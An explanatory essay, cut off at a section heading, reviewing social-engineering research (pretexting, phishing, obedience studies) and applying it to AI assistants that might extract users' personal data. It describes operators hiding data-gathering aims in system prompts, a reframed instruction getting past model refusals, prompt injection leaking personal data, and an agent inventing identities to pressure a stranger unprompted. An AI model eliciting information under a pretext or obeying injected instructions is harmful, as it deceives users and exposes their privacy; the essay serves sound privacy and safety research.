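# What research on pretexting and social engineering predicts about AI assistants that draw out personal information

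## What pretexting is, and how an AI assistant comes to ask the questions

Social engineering is a computer security term for getting people to give up information or access by influencing them rather than by breaking a technical barrier. *Social engineering*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, collects several official definitions. The narrow ones describe an attempt to trick someone into revealing information, such as a password. The broader ones add fraud and unauthorised access, and specify that the deceiver works by "associating with the individual to gain confidence and trust". The broader wording suits AI assistants better, since a long conversation with one is a kind of association.

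Pretexting is the branch of social engineering that depends on an invented identity, situation or reason for asking, called the pretext. Elicitation means drawing information out of someone through conversation, often without asking for it directly. The FBI's *Elicitation Techniques* stresses that the asker collects the information without raising any suspicion that they are after specific facts. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues methods of attack, treats elicitation as one use of social engineering and notes that it works better when the asker already knows something about the target. Pretexting and elicitation often occur together, but not always. A caller who claims to be from the bank and demands an account number is pretexting, with hardly any elicitation. A friendly stranger at a conference who keeps steering the talk towards an employer's plans may elicit a lot without lying.

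### The Hewlett-Packard telephone records

In 2005 the computer company Hewlett-Packard wanted to know who was leaking its boardroom's business plans, so it hired outside investigators. They obtained the telephone records of directors and journalists by posing as the account holder or as a phone company employee, according to eWeek's *FTC Settles with HP Private Eyes*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, took the investigators to court. According to its announcement, *Phone Records Obtained by Deception Were Unlawfully Sold to Third Parties*, such records showed which calls were made, with their dates, times and durations.

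A congressional subcommittee held a hearing on the affair in September 2006. Its chairman, Ed Whitfield, defined pretexting as "using fraud, deceit and impersonation to acquire someone's personal records" without consent. In the hearing record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal* (2006), he also said that senior management had directed the investigation for more than a year and that the company's chief ethics lawyer had run it day to day. The company's outside counsel had written in an email that pretexting was apparently "a common investigatory method". Hewlett-Packard settled with California for $14.5 million, according to JURIST's *HP agrees to settle California pretexting suit* (2006).

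The people who wanted the information in this case didn't ask for it themselves. The company hired a firm, the firm hired subcontractors, and someone at the end of that chain made the calls. An assistant can be at the end of a similar chain. The callers lied to the phone company's staff, so the directors and journalists who lost their privacy had no chance to notice. When an assistant does the deceiving, by contrast, it lies directly to the person whose information it wants.

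US law already covered both arrangements, though only for financial records. The U.S. Code forbids obtaining, or trying to obtain, a financial institution's customer information about another person by making a "false, fictitious, or fraudulent statement" to the institution's staff or to the customer, or by using a forged or stolen document. It also forbids asking someone else to get the information, knowing they will use these methods. Anyone who knowingly and intentionally breaks this law can face up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. A bank may use these methods to test its own security. Congress passed a separate act for telephone records after the Hewlett-Packard affair.

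The clause about lying to the customer is the closest match to an AI assistant's situation, but the law covers financial customer information, so it does not apply to a chatbot that invents a reason to ask about a user's illness. The statute also refers to a "person" who makes a false statement, and does not specify whether a model's sentences count as statements by the business that deployed it.

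Impersonation remains a very common form of fraud. The FTC (2026) announced that Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, and that nearly one in three fraud reports concerned them. The FBI, which runs its own complaint centre, put the year's losses to people posing as government officials at $797.9 million. Neither total measures how often a pretext works, because both cover only people who complained and leave out those who received the same call and hung up. Both also count only money, and someone who gave away a date of birth and lost nothing by it has little reason to report it.

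### Four ways an assistant becomes the asker

An AI assistant is a chatbot people consult for help that runs on a large language model. Usually one party, the provider, trains the model, and another, the operator, deploys an assistant built on it. The operator can be a business or an individual, and gives the assistant standing instructions, called the system prompt, that the user normally does not see.

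Assistants have many honest reasons to ask personal questions, such as needing a user's income to help with a tax return. A personal question is therefore poor evidence of pretexting by itself. It becomes pretexting when the user's reason for answering doesn't match the real reason for the question. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits their mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage their decision-making. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation. An assistant that truthfully explains why it needs an income figure is using rational persuasion.

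The simplest way for an assistant to cross it is for the operator to hide the aim in the system prompt. The arrangement is the same as in the Hewlett-Packard case, except that software replaces the investigator. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, built such chatbots and tested them on 502 people. All the models they used declined a plain instruction to ask users for personal information, but a differently framed instruction got past the refusal. The method requires no model training and little technical skill. Online platforms let third parties publish a chatbot by writing only a system prompt, and OpenAI's store alone held more than three million chatbots.

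An honest operator's assistant can also be misdirected through prompt injection, in which a third party plants text in a web page or document and the assistant treats it as an instruction. Schwartzman (2024), in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, reported that planted text could make ChatGPT watch a user's conversations for particular personal data and pass them to an attacker. The weakness has persisted since then. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) reports the extraction of fictitious personal data from a deployed ChatGPT environment. Both demonstrations concern leakage. Making the assistant also ask the user for missing information seems a small further step, since the attacker already controls what the assistant does, but leakage alone does not show that users would answer.

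Providers also have a motive to draw out personal information. Zhan and colleagues point out that developers use people's conversations to improve their models, so users who say more are more valuable to them. An assistant may come to ask more than the task requires without anyone explicitly deciding that it should, if training favours replies that keep people talking. El-Sayed and colleagues similarly observe that chatbots can persuade without having been designed to. The result might be elicitation without a pretext, because it would be partly true that each question helps the assistant give better help. This is evidence that providers have a motive, but it falls far short of showing that assistants draw out information in this way.

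Finally, a model might seek information in pursuit of a goal that nobody gave it. The nearest case so far comes from a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Alspach (2026) reported in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* that an agent in the test invented online identities to pressure a stranger into approving malicious code, although nobody had told it to deceive people. The agent was seeking approval rather than information, and its target was not its own user. Still, the case undercuts one reason for dismissing the possibility, which is that models deceive people only when told to.

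An investigator would have to look in a different place for each of these. An operator's hidden aim is in the system prompt, and an injected aim is in whatever the assistant has just read. A provider's motive would show in training choices, if anywhere. A goal of the model's own may not be written down anywhere. In every case, the user sees only a reasonable-sounding question from a familiar assistant.

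### The stranger on the telephone

All four differ from the AI fraud that makes the news, in which software helps a criminal pose as someone else. The FBI's report on 2025, the first to count AI-related scams separately, listed 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to FOX 5 NY's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The scammers' tools included fake social profiles, cloned voices and forged identity documents. Some who impersonated government officials used AI-generated voice messages, according to MeriTalk (2026).

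In those scams, the scammer starts the conversation and must first convince the victim of a false identity, so the standard defence is to check that identity. When a text message demands an unpaid road toll, for example, the FTC (2026) advises people to contact the toll agency through a number or website they know is real. This advice doesn't help against an assistant with a hidden aim. The user started the conversation on the genuine site, and the assistant is openly a program, so only its purpose is false. Tests of candour about identity will miss this too. In June 2026, the UK institute AISI published a benchmark on whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked, and an assistant could pass it perfectly while concealing why it asks for a user's birthday.

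Even good evidence on impersonation by strangers applies only indirectly to AI assistants, because a stranger has to invent a reason to be trusted, while an assistant may have already earned the user's trust through months of useful answers.

### Computers as social actors

Most research on compliance studies one person making a request of another. Researchers usually extend it to software through Computers Are Social Actors, a theory that Clifford Nass and colleagues developed in the early 1990s. It holds that people automatically apply ordinary social rules to computers, even though they know the machine is not a person. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still bases a discussion of politeness between people and language models on this theory.

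Nass's founding experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. As Heyselaar (2023) describes it in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, a computer presented participants with 20 facts about American culture and then gave them a 12-question test. It told them all that they had answered the same eight questions correctly, and it praised its own teaching. Participants then rated its performance, either on that same computer or on an identical one in the next room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. People tend to be kinder to an interviewer who asks about himself than to a third party who asks the same questions, and the participants treated the computer the same way. When interviewed afterwards, they denied having done so, according to *Mobile Health Interventions*, a paper on relationship-building in health apps.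 If that is right, asking users whether an assistant has influenced them is a poor way to find out.

The comparison was based on 20 people. Heyselaar repeated it in 2022 with 132 people, following the original scripts, and both ratings were 5.7. She attributes the earlier result to novelty. In the early 1990s, even people who used computers every day mostly typed documents and email, so a computer that seemed to converse was strange to them. According to the original theory, novelty could not be the explanation, because the response was automatic in everybody and would not fade with experience. That strong form of the theory now looks wrong, at least for desktop computers.

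Heyselaar acknowledges the study's limits. It could not use the original model of computer, and people today may assume that all machines share their data, in which case participants might have been polite on both. The scores fit this second possibility fairly well. Both groups in 2022 rated the computer about as highly as the polite group had in 1994, and well above the group that had gone next door. But the 2022 participants were Dutch and took part nearly thirty years later, so comparing the average scores can only keep the question open.

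It is debatable how much these findings apply to AI assistants. The experimenters deliberately removed social signals from their computer, which had no voice or face and never called itself "I" or used the participant's name. Present-day assistants write in the first person, adapt to what the user just said and produce sympathetic replies, so a null result with that computer is weak evidence about them. Heyselaar accepts that chatbots are new enough to get a social response for now, but expects it to fade. She cites a three-week study in which people rated a chatbot friend lower on intimacy and likability with each interaction.

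*The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* reports another possible revision to the theory, in which people who use such systems a great deal develop separate scripts for dealing with them, and these gradually replace the scripts they use with other people. The paper does not apply this idea to disclosure. But a habit of answering whatever the assistant asks, because the answers usually improve the help, would be such a script, and no experiment with human askers would reveal it.

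### What it takes for a finding to carry over

Since the theory cannot carry the whole load, each device of the human pretexter needs a separate case. Three questions settle how strong that case is:

1. Is the effect solid when a human being asks?
2. Has anyone tested it with a chatbot asking?
3. Do the conditions that the effect needs exist in conversations with an assistant?

The human evidence needs checking before anyone extends it to machines. The politeness experiment, for example, had only ten people per group, yet designers and theorists relied on its result for three decades before anyone repeated it directly.

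A test with a chatbot has to involve real people. Having software score a model's output for persuasive content is much cheaper, but a researcher on the AI Security Institute's human-influence work explains in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* that this falls short because an argument's effect depends on who reads it, what they thought beforehand and the context in which they meet it. The team therefore relies on randomised trials, with almost 100,000 participants to date. The same reasoning applies to questions, because a transcript can show that the assistant asked for an address but not whether a person would have given one.

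The human and assistant cases differ most in their conditions. The FTC reports that some of the costliest impersonation scams open with a fake security alert and depend on a frightened victim. Someone asking an assistant for a recipe is not frightened, so a tactic that relies on fear may fail. El-Sayed and colleagues name three conditions that favour the assistant: it can adjust its approach to each reply, it can move in steps too small to notice over a long exchange, and almost no human reviews what it writes. A caller working through a list of numbers has little time to proceed that gradually.

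### Complying, telling much and telling the truth

Studies of these devices also differ in what they count as success. They may measure the compliance rate (the share of people asked who do what was requested), the amount disclosed, or truthful disclosure (the part of the disclosed information that is correct). These measures hardly needed separating in the Hewlett-Packard affair, because a phone-company employee who complied was reading from an accurate record. A chatbot user answers from their own knowledge, and can comply with a request by giving a false answer.

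Zhan and colleagues' results differ by measure. On compliance, more than 90% of the people who talked to one of the data-seeking chatbots disclosed something, compared with 24% of those given a voluntary form instead. The chatbots that asked outright and those that gave some help before asking collected the most information, with no significant difference between the two. The researchers could confirm false answers from 40 participants, 33 of whom had talked to one of those two kinds of chatbot. Only four had talked to the kind that offered sympathy and stories in return, which collected fewer items. The software that tallied disclosures did not distinguish false answers, such as an invented age, from true ones.

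Ranking the chatbots by volume alone would therefore mark the pushy ones as the most dangerous, which might be wrong. The right measure depends on the purpose. An estimate of harm to users should give false answers much less weight, but a system that monitors conversations for elicitation should count them fully, because a user who makes up a birthday has usually become suspicious.

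## The pretext: an invented role and a reason to ask

A sensible person would want to know who a stranger is, why they need the information, and why they need it now, so a pretext has to cover all three. A caller posing as help desk staff can do this in one sentence, by saying that technical support is trying to fix a network fault this afternoon.

Government auditors have tried a story of this kind on staff of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, at least three times. In the 2007 test, a caller posing as a support technician asked 102 people to help with a computer problem by giving their user name and temporarily changing their password to one the caller suggested. Sixty-one complied, including managers, CBS News reported in *Official: IRS Computer Security Is Lax*. Similar tests worked on 71% of the staff contacted in 2001 and 35% in 2004, according to the Journal of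 Accountancy. It makes little sense to quote a single success rate for a pretext when the results vary this much for similar stories at the same employer.

Some staff later told the auditors that they had complied because the scenario sounded believable, and some had had computer trouble before, according to FCW's *IRS employees fall for faux password scam* (2007). They also didn't think that changing a password to one the caller had chosen was the same as disclosing it. In an earlier round, some had network problems when the call came, so the request seemed logical to them, as Fox News reported in *Third of IRS Workers Fell for Hackers*. A caller who rings enough offices will reach a few where the network really is down. Other employees looked for the caller's name in the staff directory, failed to find it, and complied anyway, apparently because the reason for the call was convincing enough.

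### A friend's name and almost no reason

An experiment in phishing shows the opposite case, an identity with hardly any reason attached. Phishing means sending messages that impersonate someone trustworthy to obtain sensitive information. In April 2005, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005, *Social Phishing*) collected friendships that Indiana University students had made public on social network sites. They then sent 487 students an email that seemed to come from a friend. The email said only "hey, check this out!" and gave a link, according to Schneier's *Phishing Studies*. The link led to a site outside the university's domain that asked for the student's university username and password. Another 94 students got the same message from an invented person with a university address.

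Among the students who thought a friend had written to them, 349 (72%) entered a valid password, compared with 15 (16%) of those who heard from an invented person.

These numbers are unusually reliable. The ethics board had waived consent, so the percentages cover everyone targeted, including students who ignored the email, and not just volunteers. The researchers also checked each password with the university's own login service, which confirmed whether it was genuine without their having to store it. The main weakness is that the team picked students who had published a lot about themselves, in order to represent typical phishing victims and not typical students. The 72% figure may therefore be too high for students in general, though this selection is less able to explain the gap between the two groups.

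Students also responded to cues other than the sender's identity. A university address alone was enough for one in six, and the researchers suspect that the university's name in the link helped too. Many also didn't check whether the story made sense. In a further test, because of a programming error, 260 students received a message addressed to somebody else that named them as its original author, and 139 of them (53%) still entered their passwords.

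When the researchers explained the experiment and opened a blog for comments, they received 440 posts in three days. None of the people who posted admitted to falling for it. Surveys on whether people have ever given information to an impostor will therefore miss many who did.

### Passwords in the street

The best-known figures on pretexting come from asking strangers for their passwords face to face. Cazier and Botelho (2010), in *Password Collection through Social Engineering*, simulated an attack in the business district of a large financial centre, in a hospital and on a university campus. They found that 73% of respondents shared a password, and people with recent security training were just as likely to do so as people without. In an older survey at London's Waterloo station, 75% of the people questioned gave their work password without further prompting, and a simple trick got it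 from another 15%, according to eWEEK (2003). The organisers of a security trade show ran that survey as publicity, so they stood to gain from an alarming result.

Both percentages leave out the people who didn't stop, including anyone who distrusted the stranger asking. *Human Exploits in Cybersecurity* (Kaufer, 2016) includes the refusals. At the University of Arizona, Kaufer's helpers approached 658 passers-by with a fake survey and a raffle, and 118 (18%) took part. About 27% of those 118 supplied the whole set of details that Kaufer considered most dangerous: name, date and place of birth, mother's maiden name and the last five digits of their social security number. That is roughly 5% of everyone approached. That figure may be slightly too low, because the 118 exclude people who filled in the form but withdrew once they learned its purpose.

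If passers-by had been as reluctant to stop for Cazier and Botelho as they were for Kaufer, the 73% rate among respondents would equal about 13% of the people approached. This is only an illustration, because one study took place on a campus in Arizona and the other in a financial district.

The inflated figure may be more relevant to an assistant, though, because people who use one are already willing to talk, and most of the refusals in Kaufer's study happened before anyone had asked a question. But the people left in the sample don't represent assistant users. Those who stop for a stranger may be unusually trusting or keen on a raffle, whereas people who open an assistant simply have a task to do.

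A street survey also can't tell a real password from an invented one, because the only way to check is to break into someone's account. Kaufer's team recorded whether each question had an answer and then shredded the answers. That was right for the participants, but it makes the team's 27% an upper limit on truthful disclosure, as is any count of passwords that nobody tried. Jagatic and colleagues' result at least shows that high rates don't always come from people making things up.

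Kaufer also compared two pretexts by having the helpers wear the badge of a children's book charity in some sessions and that of a market research firm in others. He expected the charity to do better, but the difference was small, with 28.3% of its respondents giving the full set of details against 26.2% of the firm's. In his regression, the charity did better when the prize was an iPad, but the iPad on its own was associated with less disclosure than a pizza voucher. With about 30 people for each combination, I would not rely much on either result.

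The differences between the helpers were larger. The least successful persuaded 4 of 47 people to take part and the most successful 33 of 121, though all had the same script and badges. Practice may explain some of this gap, since two helpers worked an extra day. Still, the gap suggests that much of a pretext's success depends on who delivers it. A model that has learned an effective manner can use it in every conversation at once.

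### Whether the reason has to be any good

One experiment suggests that almost any reason makes people more likely to agree to a request. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at a New York university and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard a real reason, that the person asking was in a rush, and others heard an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a photocopier.

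The researchers expected people to follow a script of agreeing to a favour if the asker gave a reason, whatever the reason was. They also expected people to start thinking once the favour became a nuisance. They counted a favour as small if the asker had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as big if the asker had more.

| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
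| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for big ones. Popular accounts usually leave out the result for big favours and call "because" a magic word. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman re-examined the data. With both sizes of favour combined, compliance was 37.5% without a reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one. The empty reason therefore raised compliance by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11, which is hard to distinguish from chance. For small favours alone, the gain was 33 points with a standard error of 14, but there were only 15 people in each group. The evidence that empty reasons work better for small favours than for big ones is weaker still, because the difference between the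 two gains is 33 points with a standard error of 19.

Attempts to repeat the effect have had little success. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Folkes also sent people to photocopiers and varied what they said. Fewer people gave way to someone who said they didn't want to wait than to someone who said they felt really sick, so they were evidently listening to the reason. Two more of her copier studies, with 42 and 96 people, failed to reproduce the original result, though they weren't exact repeats because she changed the wording. Langer and her co-authors replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", which is reasonable but much more modest than the lesson marketing books have drawn. Irrational Labs, a behavioural science consultancy, reports that in a later trial of teenagers wearing activity monitors, adding "because your participation is precious" to daily text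 reminders made no measurable difference to how long they wore them.

This evidence suggests that an attacker can't count on an empty reason working, and that people will often notice a bad one. It is less clear whether the same is true of requests for personal information. Langer and colleagues measured the size of a favour by the trouble it caused. A date of birth takes two seconds to type, and any harm comes later, so asking for one could pass as a small favour even when the consequences are large. We can't tell from the photocopier studies whether it does.

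A less famous experiment in the same paper may be closer to an assistant's situation. The researchers mailed a pointless five-item questionnaire to doctors and to people picked from the Manhattan telephone directory. The covering letter had no letterhead and gave no purpose. When the letter took a form the researchers thought normal for business mail (a signed request or an unsigned demand), 55% of the doctors returned the questionnaire, compared with 32% when the form was unusual. The pattern reversed among the other recipients, with 20% returning it when the form was normal and 37% when it was unusual. The researchers suggested afterwards that these people were used to different letters. Each figure comes from about 20 people, and the explanation deserves some suspicion because it came after the results. If it is right, people can comply with a request that gives no reason as long as it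 looks like the ones they deal with every day, as a follow-up question does to regular users of an assistant.

### What an assistant has left to invent

A caller has to invent the whole pretext, but an AI assistant gets most of it from the user's task. The task gives the assistant a role and a reason to ask, and it explains the timing, since the question comes when the answer seems to be needed. As long as the question fits the task, the assistant has nothing to lie about except what happens to the answer.

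In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, a voluntary form used as a baseline gave people a reason to share personal details by offering a more personalised conversation in return. Only 6% of the people who saw the form answered every question, while over 80% of those who talked to the data-seeking chatbots responded to all of the chatbot's personal questions. Being in a conversation appears to have had more effect than an explicit reason did.

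The comparison is imperfect because the form came before the chat and asked for everything at once. The chatbot's users were also paid to hold a conversation and believed the study was about their experience of it. That was a pretext too, though a benign one that the researchers later explained, and it gave participants a reason to keep answering that an ordinary user doesn't have.

Users do consider whether a question fits the task. Participants rated the questions of the chatbots that asked outright, or that helped first and then asked, as less relevant and less justified than those of an ordinary chatbot. The sympathetic chatbot's ratings did not differ significantly from the ordinary chatbot's. Yet it asked for personal data about as often as the first two, and with the same hidden purpose. The ratings therefore reflected whether the questions seemed to belong where they came up, not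 whether they were in fact justified.

One participant was thinking of changing jobs and wanted advice. The chatbot asked about the participant's trouble with colleagues, and then for a name and age. "I was expecting it to ask about my skills", the participant wrote afterwards. Another participant had been talking freely about brothers and sisters, including their names, addresses and occupations, and found it odd when the chatbot suddenly asked for contact information. The details about the siblings were arguably more sensitive than a phone number and concerned people who had not consented, but they were relevant to the conversation.

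This fits Folkes's findings better than the reading of Langer's in which the word "because" is enough to win compliance. People notice what reason they are given, or that they are given none. Noticing didn't protect them much, because most of those who found the questions unjustified still answered at least some of them, though some answers were false. To ask an off-task question, an assistant would need a traditional pretext, such as a false claim that it must have the user's age to give careers advice. It is an open question whether such a reason would lead people to disclose more than the question alone does. Disclosure is already high without one, so a reason probably couldn't increase the amount much, though it might do more to make the answers truthful.

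### The same question in two settings

If the assistant doesn't need to say anything false, honesty is the wrong test for its questions. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a better one. It holds that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. On this view, a patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem loses no privacy, even if the doctor tells a specialist. But if the doctor tells the patient's employer, the doctor breaks the norms of medicine, even though the information is the same and the patient shared it willingly.

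Describing a flow of information means specifying whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. Nissenbaum calls these terms the transmission principle. For example, information may be shared in confidence, because the law requires it, or on the condition that the recipient use it for only one purpose.

Suppose a user asks a travel assistant to book a flight from London to Tokyo, and the assistant asks for a passport number. The user is both the subject and the sender of this information, and the assistant receives it only to pass it to the airline. The user knows from earlier trips that airlines routinely need passport details for international flights because governments require them. The user also understands that the number is for this booking. A travel agent would ask for it at the same point.

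Now suppose the user has only asked where to go in October. The assistant suggests Japan, Portugal and Morocco, and asks for a passport number, a request that would seem strange from a human travel agent handing over brochures. The person, the sender and the kind of information are all unchanged. But no airline is involved yet, so the number goes only to the assistant's operator, and no recognised terms exist for sharing it.

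The assistant could justify the question by saying, for instance, that it wants to check the visa rules. A user in a hurry might accept this. But visa rules depend mainly on nationality and sometimes on the passport's expiry date, not on the passport number. An honest assistant would ask which country's passport the user holds. Comparing what the assistant asks for with what its stated reason requires is a fairly practical way to find a pretext, because it doesn't depend on knowing anyone's intentions.

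The assistant could also change the situation so that the same question seems reasonable. Jagatic and colleagues imagined a phisher who locks a victim's account by entering wrong passwords, then writes to the victim about a security threat, when a request for information makes sense. A travel assistant could do this more gently by offering to hold a cheap fare to Lisbon while the user thinks it over. The offer turns a conversation about traveling in October into a booking, where asking for a passport number is normal. Good sales assistants do this too, so the change of subject alone doesn't prove that the assistant is using a pretext.

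Contextual integrity has a weakness here because it relies on settled norms, and people have dealt with travel agents for much longer than with software that books flights, remembers last year's holiday and discusses a divorce. If a user gives a passport number for a flight in March and the assistant brings it up in a conversation about a mortgage in June, reasonable people could disagree about which setting's norms apply. An operator that wants the data will prefer the most permissive interpretation.

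Even in the plain booking, the assistant can misuse the user's information without sending a suspicious message. It can ask for the number at the right moment, pass it to the airline, and also copy it into a profile that the operator sells. The user would see the same question and get the same ticket from an honest operator. An investigator would have to trace where the number was stored to find the difference.

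## Authority cues: titles, institutions and machine expertise

An authority cue is any sign, such as a title, a uniform, a letterhead or an expert tone, that people ought to obey or believe the asker. A police officer who stops a car can require the driver to give a name. A pharmacist can't require customers to say what other medicines they take, but most will, because they assume the pharmacist has a good reason to ask. An impostor can fake both the officer's right to command and the pharmacist's reputation for knowledge. With an AI assistant, however, a user may believe everything it writes without feeling any duty to obey it.

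### Shocks and overdoses

The best-known research on obedience is an experiment that the psychologist Stanley Milgram published in 1963. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes the design. Milgram brought 40 men aged 20 to 50 to Yale University, where each played a "teacher" and believed he was assisting the experimenter. Each was told to give another man electric shocks, which were fake. If a volunteer wanted to stop, the experimenter replied with up to four scripted prods, such as telling him that the experiment required him to continue. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports that 65% of the volunteers went all the way to 450 volts. The experimenter was in charge of the session, but he was also a scientist at a famous university who presumably knew whether the shocks were dangerous. The volunteers who continued may therefore have been obeying him,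 trusting his knowledge, or both.

In 1966, Charles Hofling tested whether nurses in a working hospital would obey a caller who claimed to be a doctor. The caller, "Dr Smith", telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He told each one to give a patient 20 mg of a drug. The pills were harmless, but their label set a daily maximum of 10 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in ten minutes. Hospital rules didn't allow telephone orders, and the drug wasn't on the ward's stock list. Twenty-one of the nurses began to comply before a hidden observer stepped in, and only one of the 22 questioned who Dr Smith was.

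In interviews afterwards, about half of the nurses who had complied said they hadn't noticed the overdose. The rest had trusted the doctor's knowledge and assumed the dose must be safe. But the nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if anyone refused, which has more to do with rank.

A 1977 attempt to repeat the study had a very different result. Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with an order for an overdose, and only two prepared to give it. This time the caller used a real physician's name, the drug was the familiar Valium, and the nurses were free to consult colleagues. JoVE's *Obedience* attributes the difference to the nurses' chance to discuss the order with others, but their knowledge of Valium could explain it equally well, since Rank and Jacobson changed all three conditions at once. In a 2020 simulation, an actor playing a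 senior physician gave 48 children's resuscitation teams an incorrect drug order, and 24 teams followed it.

Obedience in these hospital studies ranged from 11% to 95%, and was lowest where nurses could judge the order themselves or ask someone. The studies all concern professionals taking orders at work, rather than people giving away information.

### Asking for the office keys

Bullee's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Experimental social engineering*, tested the effect of authority in a fraud setting at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. In the first published analysis, 31 people playing offenders visited 118 employees in their offices and used a script to ask for their office keys. Half the offenders used authority to back up the request. Some employees had received information beforehand on how to recognise and deal with social engineering.

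Authority made no significant difference, but 37% of the employees who had received the information gave up their keys, compared with 62.5% of those who hadn't.

Other accounts, including a summary of Bullee's work by CREST, a British research centre on security threats, give the second figure as 59%, probably because the sample grew. The thesis covers 162 employees and reports rates of 58.62% and 36.96%, which correspond to 68 of 116 people and 17 of 46. The earlier percentages fit 45 of 72 people and the same 17 of 46. So the informed group apparently stayed the same while the comparison group gained 44 people, 23 of whom handed over their keys. *Physical location of smart key activators*, a related paper, supports this by reporting the same 58.6% for 116 employees. The University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017) conflicts with the thesis, giving "almost 200" employees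 for the key experiment and 162 for a telephone experiment that had 92 according to the thesis.

Authority had no detectable effect in the larger sample either, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest one, such as authority persuading one extra person in ten. With about 59 people in each group and roughly half of them complying, a difference would need to reach about 18 percentage points to stand out from chance.

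A much larger study makes a hidden effect of that kind less likely, at least for personal data. *Social engineering and the disclosure of personal identifiable information* (van der Kleij, van ‘t Hoff—De Goede and colleagues, 2023) measured what 2,426 people actually disclosed and found that an appeal to authority didn't increase it. Making people feel they owed a favour did increase it, so the experiment could detect persuasion. This result matters more here than the earlier one because participants were giving away information about themselves, not a key.

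Authority may have added so little at Twente partly because the request was already a good pretext without it. Each offender described a problem, offered a solution and asked for the key. The solution was apparently to take the key to one of the machines that activate the building's electronic keys, saving the employee a walk. Employees close to a machine were about as likely to agree as those further away, so the saved effort doesn't seem to have persuaded them. Bullee told the university that people often handed over a whole set of keys, including those to their home and car.

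Still, about two in five people refused (59% complied), and a title might have persuaded some of them. Perhaps a stranger who walks into an office and confidently explains a problem with the locks already seems entitled to be there, so a title would only repeat what the employee had assumed. This is a guess, but repeating the experiment with a hesitant, badly informed visitor could test it.

### Why authority looks stronger in case reports

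Social engineers rely heavily on authority. *On the anatomy of social engineering attacks* breaks down 74 scenarios from four books by social engineers into single exchanges between attacker and target. Authority appears considerably more often than any of the other five persuasion principles studied, which include reciprocity and liking.

All 74 attacks succeeded, however, and a collection of successes can't show what caused them. Suppose callers claim authority in 80 of every 100 attempts, and half of the attempts succeed with or without the claim. Then 40 of the 50 successes will include a claim of authority. Someone who reads only about those 50 will conclude that claiming authority works, although in this example it has no effect. Finding out whether it helps would require data on the failures too, and people who write books about their skill at deception have little reason to include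 many.

The case reports still have some value, because real impostors can threaten people with arrest, a frozen account or the loss of a job. Researchers generally can't, so experiments on authority tend to test a polite version of it. Hofling's nurses had to go on working with doctors who resented refusals, whereas the Twente employees could send a stranger away without consequences. The null results are therefore good evidence about titles and official manners, but much weaker evidence about askers who can harm the target.

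### How honest the asker seems

Authority might also work by making an attacker seem more honest, even if it doesn't change how many people comply. Jones, Tornblad and colleagues tested this in *The effects of persuasion principles on perceived honesty during shoulder surfing attacks* (2025). Shoulder surfing means looking over someone's shoulder to steal information such as a password. Ninety people each read one of six versions of a story in which a visitor chats to a receptionist, then asks to use their computer. One version used as few persuasion tactics as possible, and each of the others added one type of tactic. Readers rated the visitor's honesty at each stage from 1 to 6, where 3.5 was neutral.

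| Version of the story | Honesty at the start | Honesty at the request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.17 | 4.18 |
| Authority | 4.55 | 2.70 |
| Commitment and returned favours | 4.60 | 3.27 |
| Distraction | 5.20 | 2.07 |
| Liking and similarity | 4.50 | 3.07 |
| Social proof | 5.07 | 2.37 |

In every version, including the plain one, ratings began well above neutral and fell at the sensitive request. This fits truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest until something, in this case the request, makes them suspicious.

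The results give no evidence that authority made the visitor seem more honest. The visitor's rating fell by 1.85 points in the authority version and by 0.99 in the plain one, though with only 15 readers per version, that gap could be chance. The researchers had thought that authority might arouse less suspicion than other tactics, because an authority figure's confident manner resembles an honest person's, but they considered this too speculative to predict.

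Readers judged the visitor clearly dishonest in only two versions. In the distraction version, he went from calm and polite to rushed and anxious, and asked for the computer in a fast, hushed voice. In the social proof version, which relied on what other people had supposedly done, he said that other receptionists had helped him before and that the receptionist could blame him if anyone made a fuss. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that readers may have reacted more to his odd behaviour than to the tactic itself. They suggest repeating the distraction version with an attacker whose manner doesn't change.

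An AI assistant is that kind of attacker because it writes in the same even tone before and after a sensitive question, leaving the user no change in manner to notice. The question itself can still arouse suspicion, as it did in the plain version.

But the ratings came from readers judging a character, and the receptionist complied in every version, so the ratings can't show which tactic would get a real person to comply. People also comply with askers they have doubts about, as many users did in the chatbot trial by Zhan and colleagues.

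### The belief that machines keep secrets

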